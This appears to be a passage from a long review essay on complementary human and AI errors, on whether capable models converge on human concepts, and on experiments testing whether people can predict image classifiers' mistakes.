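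Testers who can sample at random from actual use, and learn the right answers, therefore don't need to know which cues a system relies on as long as that use stays the same. They need that knowledge to judge whether a result will carry over to a new hospital, a retrained version or a situation too rare to sample. Even then, they don't have to categorize images the way the system does. An engineer who discovers that a program relies on scanner marks can test it on scanners that leave none, although no doctor would diagnose a patient from such a mark.

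## The case that machines should make different mistakes from people

A reliability test scores a machine on its own, but many machines work alongside a person who can overrule them. Some researchers therefore care most about how the pair performs, and want machines to make different mistakes from their users. A program that missed exactly the same tumors as a radiologist could not help the radiologist find any of them.

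Complementarity means that a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, argue that AI advice should aim for this. They warn that when an AI is much more accurate than its user, the user may get wrong every case the AI gets wrong, and so be unable to catch any of its errors. Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, developed a method for training models to concentrate on cases that people find hard and to hand over to a person the cases that are hard for the machine. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (2026) called for a shift from "emulative" to "complementary" alignment, meaning that developers should stop treating imitation of people as the goal.

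### How often two judges fail together

Let $e_H$ be the person's error rate and $e_M$ the machine's. The error correlation, $\phi$, measures how much more often the two fail together than independent judges of the same accuracy would. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they fail on exactly the same pictures. (For two equally accurate judges, it equals kappa, the measure of error consistency.) The chance that both fail on a picture is

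$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e_H e_M + \phi \sqrt{e_H(1-e_H)\,e_M(1-e_M)}.$$

The first term is the chance if the judges are independent. The second term adds the overlap, using a square root to convert the correlation into a probability.

Now imagine a perfect chooser, who picks the right answer whenever either judge has given it and so fails only when both are wrong. If each judge is right 80% of the time, the formula becomes $0.04 + 0.16\phi$:

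| Error correlation | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | Perfect chooser's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 32% | 4% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 16% | 12% | 88% |
| 1 | 80% | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The correlation can also be negative. At −0.25, the lowest possible value here, the two never fail together, so the perfect chooser is always right.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured this overlap on 3,957 text questions from tasks such as spotting deception or unsafe plans. Groups of three people, voting by plurality, got 62.5% right, and Anthropic's Sonnet model got 65.3%. Choosing the right answer whenever either the group or Sonnet had it would have scored 78.0%, close to the 77.5% that the formula gives for their reported correlation of 0.41. Sonnet's correlation with Google's Gemini was higher, at 0.60, so people were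 a more useful second opinion than another model. That advantage may grow, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

Agreement between a person and a machine is also weaker evidence that they are right when they tend to make the same mistakes. On yes-or-no questions, two independent judges who are each 80% accurate agree 68% of the time, and are right 94% of the time when they do. If their errors are identical, they always agree but are right only 80% of the time. A doctor who treats a human-like program's agreement as independent confirmation will therefore be far too confident. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model this mistake, known as correlation neglect, in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. They show that it can lead people to make worse decisions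 with an AI's advice than without it, even when the advice contains useful information.

### Knowing whom to believe

Real teams have no perfect chooser. When the two judges disagree, somebody has to decide which one is right. If the team decides correctly in a share $q$ of disagreements, its accuracy on yes-or-no questions is

$$P(\text{both right}) + P(\text{disagree}) \times q.$$

If two independent judges are each right 80% of the time, their combined accuracy is $0.64 + 0.32q$, where $q$ is the chance of choosing the correct answer when only one judge has it. Settling disagreements by coin toss gives 80%, no better than either judge alone. Choosing correctly three times out of four gives 88%, and choosing wrongly every time gives 64%. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi, 2022) also makes the point that different errors raise the best possible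 result and lower the worst. With more than two categories, the judges can also disagree and both be wrong.

Bansal and colleagues note that even a much weaker partner can help in principle, if its errors are independent of the other's. Suppose the machine is right 95% of the time and the person 80%. A team that always chose the right answer when either of them had it would be right 99% of the time. But in 100 pictures they would disagree on 23, and the person would be right on only 4 of those. Unless the team can pick out those 4 fairly precisely, it will do better to follow the machine every time.

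Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that confidence alone is not enough to decide between two judges. They assume that both judges are calibrated, so that each is right, for example, on 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. Even then, any fixed rule for combining the two confidences will do worse than the less accurate judge in some situations, unless it always follows the same judge except when the other is completely certain.

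Calibration describes each judge separately, so believing the more confident of two calibrated judges can still add errors. Say a machine is 90% confident about each of 100 pictures and gets 90 right. A person is 70% confident about the same pictures, and is right about 70% of all the pictures that they judge with that level of confidence. The person could still be right about all 100 of these pictures, in which case believing the machine would introduce 10 errors. To find this out, the team needs past cases in which it knows the machine's answer, the person's answer and the correct answer.

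Teams often lack such records for a new AI system. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask when a person can be sure of benefiting from an AI of uncertain quality. They show that, for numerical forecasts, a negative correlation between the person's errors and the AI's is enough if the AI's forecasts track the truth at least a little. With a positive correlation, the guarantee requires a better AI, a worse human forecaster or both. When they compared GPT-5 models with people, the error correlation was 0.96 on questions about future events and data, and 0.22 on the results of social science experiments. Changing the prompt made the correlation negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task.

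### A proposed limit on combining answers

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, try to establish exactly when combining a person's answer with a machine's can help. The person and the machine each answer a yes-or-no question and give a confidence between 0 and 1, and a rule turns the two answers and confidences into one answer. Their results are meant to cover every such rule, but not teams that discuss a case and arrive at a new answer.

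They model confidence with signal detection theory, a standard account of how people judge noisy evidence. The evidence reaching a judge varies randomly, but on average it is stronger when the true answer is yes ($\mu_1$) than when it is no ($\mu_0$). Dividing the gap by the spread of the noise, $\sigma$, gives the judge's metacognitive sensitivity:

$$d = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma}.$$

Guo and colleagues use $d$ for a judge's ability to be more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. A judge with a low $d$ is about as confident when wrong as when right, so their confidence doesn't help settle a disagreement. Guo and colleagues recommend weighting each judge's confidence by $d$. A less accurate AI may therefore be the more valuable partner if its confidence better distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones.

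Guo and colleagues conclude that no rule based on a team's answers and confidence can beat its better member unless the error correlation is below a certain threshold. They reason that as the correlation rises, the judges disagree less often, and in more of the remaining disagreements both are close to guessing. A rule can't recover information that neither judge has. For two equally accurate judges, they put the threshold at roughly the judges' accuracy, so if both were 80% accurate, the correlation would need to be below about 0.8.

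The paper's formula does not support that threshold. For two judges with accuracy $a$, the formula reduces to $a^2/(1-a)$, which is close to $a$ only when $a$ is near 50%. At 80% it gives 3.2, which sets no limit because a correlation cannot exceed 1. According to a footnote, the formula is exact only near chance, yet the paper's explanation still uses 0.8. The formula for the largest possible gain is also flawed. It gives two independent judges with 80% accuracy an extra 10 percentage points even if $d$ is 0 and their confidence gives the team no information.

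The impossibility result is also too strong. The model usually assumes that the two judges' noise follows a joint bell curve. In that case, averaging the evidence of two equally good judges cancels some of the noise unless it is perfectly correlated. Two judges who are each 80% accurate would together reach about 88% if their noise were independent and about 81% if its correlation were 0.8, so a high correlation makes the gain small but doesn't eliminate it.

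The paper's data fit this weaker conclusion. Guo and colleagues combined the answers of 145 people and 20 AI models on images from 16 categories, and put the threshold for error consistency at about 0.2. Pairs below it gained 4.2 percentage points on average, while pairs above it gained 0.3, too little to distinguish from zero. In the LAION-C tests, recent models' error consistency with people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45, so many of them may already be too similar to people for combining their answers to help much.

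### Why different errors can be harder to foresee

When a machine's errors correlate weakly with a person's, the machine is more useful as a second opinion, but the person's own sense of difficulty is a weaker guide to where the machine will fail. If a person and a machine each get 20 of 100 pictures wrong, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the machine fails on 12 of the 20 pictures that the person gets wrong and on 8 of the other 80. An overseer who checks the pictures that people find hard will then see most of the pictures the machine gets wrong, but will tend to get those same pictures wrong too.

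At a correlation of 0, the machine fails on 4 of the 20 cases the person gets wrong and 16 of the 80 the person gets right. The overseer now knows the right answer for 16 of the machine's errors instead of 8. But the machine's failure rate is 20% in both groups, so the overseer's sense of difficulty doesn't help locate those errors.

How much it helps for machines to make different mistakes depends on how the person and the machine share the work. If a doctor reads every scan before seeing the program's answer, different errors are an advantage because the disagreements show which scans to look at again. But if the doctor has time to read only a few scans, no one may ever notice the program's errors on the rest.

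A more human-like machine can also be the better partner if people find its errors easier to recognize. Two judges who are each 80% accurate reach 83.2% as a team if their errors are uncorrelated and they settle 60% of their disagreements correctly. They reach 84.8% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5 and they settle 80% of their disagreements correctly.

People seem to find human-like errors more predictable. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues gave 596 people advice about strangers' ages, criminal reoffending or dating preferences. Some of the advice was wrong only on cases people usually get wrong, and some only on cases people usually get right, but both kinds were equally accurate. Participants rated the human-like advice 0.6 points more predictable on a five-point scale, although the study did not test whether they could predict it better. When advice contradicted them, they accepted it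 43% of the time if it was human-like and 26% of the time if it was not.

Trust may explain part of that gap. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) argue in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* that people lose trust in an AI that contradicts them when they feel sure, and then ignore its advice when they need it. They propose switching between two models, one trained to agree with people where they are confident and the other to be accurate where they are not. This could preserve trust, but the first model would also confirm people's confident mistakes.

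### Different errors that come with a warning

A vision system's errors can differ from a person's and still be easy to predict. This would be true of a system that mislabeled every foggy image, as long as people could still recognize what was in the pictures.

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes an experiment with stranger failures, in which researchers planted rules in AI systems that fought simulated battles. Under one rule, the AI stopped attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. No person would fail that way, but players who understood the rule could lure enemies out of that quarter and keep the AI working. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers tell users how a system performs on particular groups of cases. This works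 only if the developers have found the pattern and users can recognize the cases it covers.

A machine's low confidence can show where it is likely to be wrong, even when nobody has found a pattern in its mistakes. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had an AI system check the accuracy of 1,918 AI-written sentences. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that gave the most common answer. The system was right on 87.7% of the sentences overall, compared with 80.6% for people's majority votes. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right on 60.5% and people on 71.3%. Using people's answers for those 280 and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

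The gain was small partly because people also got many of the 280 sentences wrong. The warning also missed about 125 of the AI's roughly 236 mistakes, which no person reviewed because they were among the sentences where the AI was more confident. Still, the 280 sentences were 15% of the total and contained 47% of the AI's errors, about three times as many as a random selection of that size would have.

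## The case that capable learners will arrive at human concepts

A machine is useful as a second opinion only while its mistakes differ from its user's, but those differences also cause trouble for overseers. Some researchers expect both the benefit and the trouble to shrink as models improve, because they see the differences as a defect of weak learners. On this view, the network that told stars from moons by their position had learned from too narrow a set of pictures, and a learner that has to cope with more varied pictures will keep only the cues that work across them, which are mostly the ones people use.

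Newer models partly fit this expectation, since vision-language models classify objects by shape more often than ResNet-50 did when shape and texture conflict. But those models also learned from text that people wrote, so they may have absorbed human concepts from it instead of arriving at them independently.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), set out one version of this view in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). An abstraction is a short summary of something complicated. A natural abstraction is a concept that many different learners would form because the structure of the world favors it. Wentworth's hypothesis has three parts:

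- **Abstractability:** for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system holds all the information that matters far away from it.
- **Convergence:** a wide variety of learners will use approximately the same summaries.
- **Human compatibility:** these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.

One of Wentworth's examples is a box of balls that bounce without losing energy. Tiny differences in where the balls start grow with every collision, so their positions soon become unpredictable. The total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay the same, and these are all that anyone outside needs to predict the box's effects. If $X$ is the full state of the balls, $f(X)$ is the summary and $Y$ is something far away, then

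$$P(Y \mid X) = P(Y \mid f(X)).$$

In other words, somebody who knows the summary can't improve a prediction about $Y$ by also learning where each ball is.

In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an interview on the AXRP podcast, Wentworth describes the telephone theorem, under which information stays relevant far away only if it passes along the chain of causes almost perfectly. For example, a detail with a 1% chance of being lost at each step has a 37% chance of surviving 100 steps, but only a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

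The theorem describes the world, and Wentworth told AXRP that the mathematics did not yet cover which learners would use these summaries. A system could perform perfectly while scrambling its input and unscrambling its output, with nothing recognizable in between. Wentworth expects natural abstractions to come from training that favors strategies that still work when the data change slightly. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a review that includes a formal proof of the telephone theorem, also criticizes the research program's progress and its relevance to alignment.

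Wentworth bases his argument about learners on how quickly babies learn words. An image of a million bits can take $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ forms, and a learner with no expectations about what counts as an apple would need roughly that many labeled examples to find the right rule. Babies need only one or two, so they must start with a strong sense of which groupings could be concepts. Natural abstractions would explain where that sense comes from, but this doesn't show that neural networks share it. ResNet-50 trained on about 1,200 ImageNet photographs per category and still learned to rely on different cues from people.

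### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, made a similar prediction about neural networks. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation. They treat images and text as different views of the same world, and conjecture that networks trained on either will arrive at similar representations of it. They found that as vision models and language models grew larger, the distances between items in the two kinds of model became more alike. For instance, if a vision model places a photograph of a cat close to one of a dog, a large language model tends to place their captions close together too.

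Huh and colleagues propose three causes:

- **Task generality:** fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. Position is enough to separate stars from moons in one set of drawings, but it is no help in counting a star's points.
- **Model capacity:** a larger network can express more solutions, so it is more likely to be able to express the best one, if there is one.
- **Simplicity:** networks tend to find simple solutions, and larger networks have a stronger tendency to do so. Those that handle the same tasks should therefore settle on the same simple representation.

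The simplest rule doesn't always match a human concept, though. The small network in the stars and moons experiment presumably learned position because that was the easiest rule for it to find.

Researchers also disagree about what the models are converging on. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus on its endpoint. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations learned from different kinds of data line up, but rejects the Platonic explanation that they are converging on an underlying reality. It argues that this reality is not itself a representation, so representations could not come to resemble it.

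### What shared concepts would do for overseers

If a network had the same concept of a cow as people do, an auditor could look for the internal state that tracks cows and check that it is inactive when the picture shows only grass. The auditor could also identify what else the network tracks, without thinking of every possible shortcut in advance. Engineers could name what they want a system to respond to and expect it to treat new cases much as they would. Wentworth gave a similar reason on AXRP for caring about the hypothesis. If it holds, researchers with the right mathematics should be able to find natural abstractions inside neural networks.

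In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth also describes a world where the hypothesis fails, and puts the chance of it at about 10% to 20%. In an extreme version, translating a human concept faithfully into a system's own terms might take more space than the system has. Researchers could still find internal states that correlate with human concepts, but the correlations would break down in new conditions. Instructions would fail too, because nothing in the system would correspond reliably to the words. Wentworth was writing about AI far more powerful than people, but a weaker vision system could have a similar problem. For example, an internal state might match "pedestrian" on every test picture but not at night.

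The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose views the essay discusses, replied that the answer depends on the kind of concept. He would not be surprised if an AI had a concept of electrons, because that concept helps predict the natural world. He would expect larger differences in concepts tied to what the AI can do, and the largest in concepts that depend on its own workings, such as "easy to understand", since what is easy depends on who is trying to understand it.

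"Hard to see" works the same way. A vision system could therefore share people's concept of a pedestrian without sharing their sense of which pedestrians are hard to spot. Overseers who use that sense to predict failures would gain little from the shared concept.

### Learners with different goals, senses and resources

According to *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024), when learners share concepts, it is almost entirely because the learners are alike. A system with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept of blue. Honeybees have a concept for the dance they use to tell each other where nectar is, but people had no use for one and needed years of study to work out what the dance meant.

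The essay illustrates the effect of resources with a game on a grid of six by six pixels. The player moves a cursor, can flip any pixel between black and white, and scores points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. A program with plenty of memory can store a separate rule for each pixel in each color, 72 in all, and never needs the concept of a top half. A program that has to be short can use four rules, but only if it groups the pixels into halves. The concepts also depend on the goal. If the player instead scores points for a black square in the middle and a white rim around it, the short program will need the concepts "middle" and "rim".

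Wentworth replied that learners with different goals or resources should still converge if they develop fairly general abilities, and that the hypothesis would be wrong if such learners did not converge. Narrower or weaker learners may use only some of the natural abstractions. Different senses delay convergence but don't prevent it. For example, people cannot see infrared light or radio waves, but both became useful concepts as human abilities grew. A system could also work without natural abstractions, but it might need exponentially more computing power or data.

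This reply makes the hypothesis less useful for many of the systems that people oversee today. A program that only looks for eye disease in retinal photographs has one kind of input and one goal, so it may never need most human concepts. A much more capable system might instead form concepts that people lack. People once classed whales as fish, and Wentworth points out that this is still the more useful grouping for thinking about body shape. Once biologists could read genomes, it made more sense for most purposes to group whales with mammals. A system with better data on tumors might regroup them in the same way. Even if it were right, doctors could not predict its answers until they had learned the new groups.

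### Measuring similarity between models

Researchers have tested convergence mainly by comparing models with one another. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) re-examined the evidence using 1,024 captioned images and 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. In each pairing, the vision model processes the image and the language model processes its caption, so each item gets two representations.

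One way to compare them is neighbor overlap. Let $N_k^V(i)$ be the $k$ items closest to item $i$ in the vision model, and $N_k^L(i)$ the $k$ closest in the language model. The score is the average share of neighbors that the two have in common across all $n$ items:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^V(i) \cap N_k^L(i)|}{k}.$$

If the models share 3 of each item's 10 nearest neighbors, the score is 0.3. Another measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the two models' similarity values for every pair of items, including pairs that are far apart.

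Even unrelated models score above zero, and on CKA the chance score tends to rise with model size. A formula in *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a CKA score of about 0.5 on 1,024 items for two unrelated models whose representations each vary equally along 512 independent directions. Neighbor overlap with $k = 10$ has a chance score of only about 0.01 on the same items, whatever the size of the models.

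Deeper models also have more chances of a lucky match, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons, while two 48-layer models give 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a permutation test:

1. Compare every pair of layers and keep the highest score, $s_{obs}$.
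2. Shuffle the captions so that each image is paired with a random one. This removes any real connection but leaves the models unchanged.
3. Repeat the whole comparison on the shuffled pairs, again keeping the highest score.
4. Do this many times, with a new shuffle each time.
5. Rank the real score together with the shuffled ones, and take the score 95% of the way up as the cutoff, $c$. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 scores.
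6. Rescale the real score so that anything at or below the cutoff becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1:

$$s_{cal} = \max\left(\frac{s_{obs} - c}{1 - c},\ 0\right).$$

Suppose two small models score 0.4 with a cutoff of 0.2, and two large models score 0.6 with a cutoff of 0.5. The large models look more alike by raw score, but after calibration the small models score 0.25 and the large ones 0.20.

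Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. More capable models thus increasingly agreed on which items were neighbors, but they did not agree on the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, which says that networks converge on shared local neighborhoods. This is a weaker claim than the Platonic one, since models that agreed on every distance would also agree on neighbors.

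If only the weaker claim is true, people might still recognize a model's categories, because a category depends on which items are grouped together and not on the exact distances between them. But two models can place mostly the same images near each other and still put the boundary between "benign" and "malignant" in different places.

### Structure versus geometry

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) pointed out that neighbor overlap, unlike CKA, covers only nearby items and ignores exact distances. Either difference could explain why the trend in neighbor overlap survived calibration.

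To separate them, they built a measure that covers the whole collection but ignores exact distances. It uses a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects every item. A program builds the tree by going through the possible links from shortest to longest and keeping each one that joins two groups not yet connected. For 1,024 items, the tree has 1,023 links. The score is the share of links that appear in both models' trees.

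All 204 pairs of models scored above chance on this measure, and more capable models generally scored higher. You and colleagues then also required the lengths of the shared links to match. They gave each shared link between items $i$ and $j$ the weight

$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_V(i,j) - \log D_L(i,j)|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $D_V$ and $D_L$ are the distances in the two models, adjusted for overall scale, and a smaller $\tau$ makes the test stricter. A link that is 10% longer in one model gets a weight of 0.91 at $\tau = 1$, 0.39 at $\tau = 0.1$ and almost nothing at $\tau = 0.01$. They applied the same weights to shared neighbors.

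| Strictness ($\tau$) | Neighbor score kept | Spanning-tree score kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Scores necessarily fell as the test became stricter, but the tendency for more capable models to score higher also weakened, for both neighbors and spanning trees. You et al. conclude that models converge on which items are related, locally and globally, but much less on how far apart the items are.

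Shi and colleagues dispute the global part of this conclusion. A spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbor, and these links made up about 88% of the links the models shared. The tree score therefore mostly reflects neighbor overlap. The models shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but larger models were not shown to share more of them.

They also found that the calibration can erase a real trend. The highest real score may come from one pair of layers, while the cutoff depends on other layers where chance scores are higher. For the LLaMA-1 language models, calibration changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the network, the trend kept its direction. It is therefore still unclear whether models converge in their overall geometry.

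The evidence from neighbors has a weakness too. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke and colleagues, 2026) found that neighbor overlap collapsed on larger collections unless $k$ grew in proportion, and concluded that models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute the collapse at least partly to the test becoming finer as the collection grows. Among 1,000 photographs, a husky's ten nearest neighbors might be dogs of any breed, while among a million they might all be huskies in the same pose. Either explanation leaves less evidence that models agree on fine distinctions, such as those that can separate a benign lesion from a malignant one.

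### Convergence without people

None of these measurements compared the models with people. Models can resemble one another without resembling people, as Geirhos and colleagues found in 2021 when they compared errors. Models can also share predictive patterns that people do not use.

Models can converge for reasons that have little to do with human concepts. Developers train them with similar methods and on overlapping data. Much of that data comes from people, who choose what to photograph and write the captions. It may well push models toward human concepts, but it also contains shortcuts, such as the grass around cows in photographs. People who write about cows often mention fields too. A vision model and a language model could therefore both place cows close to pastures and score highly on neighbor overlap, even if neither had learned to separate the animal from its background.

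*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) argues that similarity between models cannot establish what the models represent. It draws on a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about minds. Suppose an internal state usually responds to dogs but also responds to a horse in poor light. The state could mean "dog", in which case the response to the horse was a mistake, or "dog or dimly lit horse", in which case there was no mistake. Correlations alone don't settle which is right. Landau and Keren recommend studying how the rest of the network uses the state and how the state contributes to success and failure. An auditor who finds a state that responds to cows would have to check whether it means "cow" or "cow or pasture" before relying on it.

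How much overseers can rely on shared concepts also depends on what produces them. Concepts that come from the structure of the world should survive a change in training, but developers could lose those that come from human photographs and captions if they switch to radar or simulated scenes. Developers can also train for human concepts directly, as Lampinen and Greff did using odd-one-out judgments.

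## Can people tell when an image classifier will fail?

People have to oversee today's systems with the intuitions they already have, even if more capable systems do arrive at human concepts. Researchers have tested those intuitions by showing people pictures and asking how a classifier would label them. In some experiments, untrained people predicted the machine's errors well, while in others they did worse than chance. The results conflict mostly because the experiments gave people different tasks.

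Most of the experiments also used classifiers from 2021 or earlier, which newer models have surpassed, so their results are better evidence of how people reason about machines than of where current systems fail.

### Picking out the pictures that machines get wrong

The strongest evidence that people can tell when an image classifier will fail comes from five experiments in *When will AI misclassify?* (Nartker, Zhou and Firestone, 2023). The experiments used natural adversarial images, which are unaltered photographs that many models misclassify. In the first experiment, ordinary people accurately predicted which photographs machines would misclassify.

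In the next three experiments, people also anticipated what the wrong answer would be. Some of these mistakes make sense in hindsight: a machine might label a bird casting a shadow as a sundial, or a straw beach umbrella as a broom. The results also showed that people were doing more than picking out untypical pictures. The first four experiments gave people two alternatives to choose from. In the fifth, photographs appeared one at a time in a continuous stream, as they might for somebody monitoring a real system, and people could still anticipate the errors. (People can often guess the labels that machines give to artificial adversarial images too, according to *Humans can decipher adversarial images*.)

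*Trivial or impossible* (Meding, 2021) reports a similar result for ordinary test pictures. The networks in the study, whatever their design, all classified the same 46.0% of ImageNet's validation pictures correctly and all failed on the same 11.5%, not counting pictures with faulty labels. People could tell the two groups of pictures apart with 81.4% accuracy.

Both studies made the task easier than it would be in everyday oversight. Meding's comparison left out the pictures on which some networks succeeded and others failed, and natural adversarial images are photographs that researchers chose because machines misclassify them. An overseer would see a few failures among many successes, with plenty of borderline cases.

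### Predicting one answer at a time

In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) gave people a harder task. Participants saw a photograph with two category names and predicted which one ResNet-50 would choose. When ResNet-50 was wrong, the two names were its answer and the correct one. For example, it labeled one photograph of a barn as a flagpole, so a participant who assumed ResNet-50 would label the photograph as they did would have wrongly predicted "barn".

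That expectation is belief projection. Someone who recognized every picture and always expected the classifier to agree with them would predict all of its right answers and none of its errors. The 76 participants who had no help came fairly close to this, predicting 85% of the right answers but only 33% of the errors. Random guessing would have predicted about 50% of each.

Belief projection was stronger for categories that people knew well. Expert overseers may therefore be least likely to expect a mistake on the cases they find obvious, though the study did not test experts.

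*Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI* (Mueller, 2020) describes the same habit and gives a reason why a classifier's answers may encourage it. A widely used set of 1,000 ImageNet categories has more than 100 kinds of dog but no category for dogs in general, so a classifier trained on it has to name a specific breed even for a picture of an unfamiliar dog. An answer such as "Chesapeake Bay Retriever" sounds like expert knowledge, even if it is little more than a guess.

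A later experiment, reported in *The Unreasonable Ineptitude of Deep Image Classification Networks* (Mueller, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021), tested people and six popular classifiers on pictures of ten kinds of tool, altered in 17 ways. None of the alterations made the tools much harder for people to recognize, but almost all of them made nearly every classifier less accurate, often drastically. The errors people expected the classifiers to make were closer to human errors than to the classifiers' actual errors. This may be because people recognize objects so easily after changes such as rotation or a new background that they don't think of those changes as a difficulty.

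Bos and colleagues found in 2019 that people did not learn to predict a classifier's performance over several trials. Some of the same researchers added feedback after every picture in a later study, *Won't you see my neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022). They asked 149 people to predict whether a classifier would label photographs as related to baseball. Each person judged three blocks of 20 photographs, and the 35% who scored highest on the last block earned a bonus.

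The classifier was right on 14 of the 20 photographs in every block, so anyone who always predicted success would have scored 14. People who saw only the photographs averaged 12.0, 13.4 and 12.8 in the three blocks. They did somewhat better after the first block, but their average never reached 14.

### Why a low score can hide some skill

A score below 14 does not prove that people had no idea where the classifier would fail. Let $h$ be the number of failures that a person correctly predicts in a block, and $f$ the number of successes that they wrongly predict to be failures. Their score is

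$$14 + h - f.$$

Suppose somebody predicts five failures and is right about two. They score 13, one less than a person who always predicts success. To score more than 14, they would have to be right about more than half of the failures they predict. But 40% of the photographs they picked were failures, compared with 30% of the whole block, so their choices would still help somebody decide what to check.

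Participants may have had some sense of when the classifier would fail. They could comment on each photograph before learning the classifier's answer, and they did so 70% of the time when it wrongly labeled a photograph as baseball, compared with 53% to 61% for its other results. Perhaps they noticed something odd about these photographs, even if they couldn't reliably predict the classifier's answer.

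Individual failures become harder to predict as classifiers improve, because they become rarer. Suppose a classifier gets 50 of 1,000 pictures wrong, and an overseer who sees one failure next to one success can pick out the failure 80% of the time. If the overseer's impressions of difficulty follow bell curves of equal width for failures and successes, the 100 pictures that look hardest will contain about 21 of the 50 failures, compared with about 5 in a random 100. But the overseer would be right to bet on failure for only two or three individual pictures, because success is still more likely on each of the others.

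Ranking pictures by difficulty is therefore a different task from predicting whether the system will fail on a given one. An overseer with time to check 100 answers benefits from a good ranking even if most of those answers turn out to be correct. Someone deciding whether to act on one answer needs to know how likely it is to be wrong, which depends partly on how often the system fails overall.

People can also be badly wrong about that overall rate. Yang and colleagues chose pictures so that ResNet-50 was wrong on 67% of them, and gave participants no feedback that could have revealed this. On average, participants without help predicted an error on only about 27% of the pictures. They did poorly partly because they expected the classifier to be more accurate than it was. They did predict errors more often when ResNet-50 was wrong (33%) than when it was right (15%), so they had some sense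 of which pictures it was likely to misclassify.

The experiments therefore conflict less than their headline results suggest. People have a useful sense of which pictures a classifier is likely to get wrong, especially when the contrast is strong. But without help or information about the failure rate, they mostly assume that the classifier will get a picture right if they can.

### What explanations add

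Designers often try to correct this assumption by showing people something about how a classifier reached its answer. The most common tool is a saliency map, which marks the image regions that most influenced a model's output. *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (Folke, Li and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such maps help people predict ResNet-50's errors.

They divided 160 people into four equal groups. One group had no help, one had saliency maps, one had four example pictures from the two possible categories, and one had both maps and examples. Everybody saw 89 pictures: 30 that ResNet-50 classified correctly, 29 ordinary ones that it misclassified, and 30 natural adversarial ones that it misclassified. For example, ResNet-50 labeled an ordinary photograph of an accordion as a vacuum cleaner and a natural adversarial photograph of an accordion as a breastplate.

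Folke and colleagues report their results as log-odds. A log-odds value $x$ corresponds to a probability of

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

For people without help, the value for natural adversarial errors was −1.06, which gives 26%. Saliency maps added 1.01, raising the value to −0.05, or 49%. The same conversion for the other groups gives these chances that a typical participant predicted the machine's answer:

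| Help | Natural adversarial errors | Ordinary errors | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 27% | 97% |
| Saliency maps | 49% | 44% | 95% |
| Examples | 35% | 32% | 88% |
| Both | 47% | 39% | 88% |

Without help, people predicted ordinary errors about as poorly as natural adversarial ones. Saliency maps nearly doubled their success on the adversarial errors and only slightly reduced it on the classifier's correct answers. But even with the maps, people still missed about half of the adversarial errors, which is no better than chance. Examples helped less and made people much more likely to predict an error when the classifier was right. Showing people both maps and examples worked slightly worse than showing them the maps alone.

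False alarms matter more in ordinary use, where most answers are correct. If people behaved the same way with a classifier that made 50 ordinary errors in 1,000 pictures, they would catch about 14 errors and raise 26 false alarms without saliency maps. With the maps, they would catch about 22 errors and raise 51 false alarms. The maps would therefore add 33 checks and catch 8 more errors, which is probably worthwhile if each check takes little effort.

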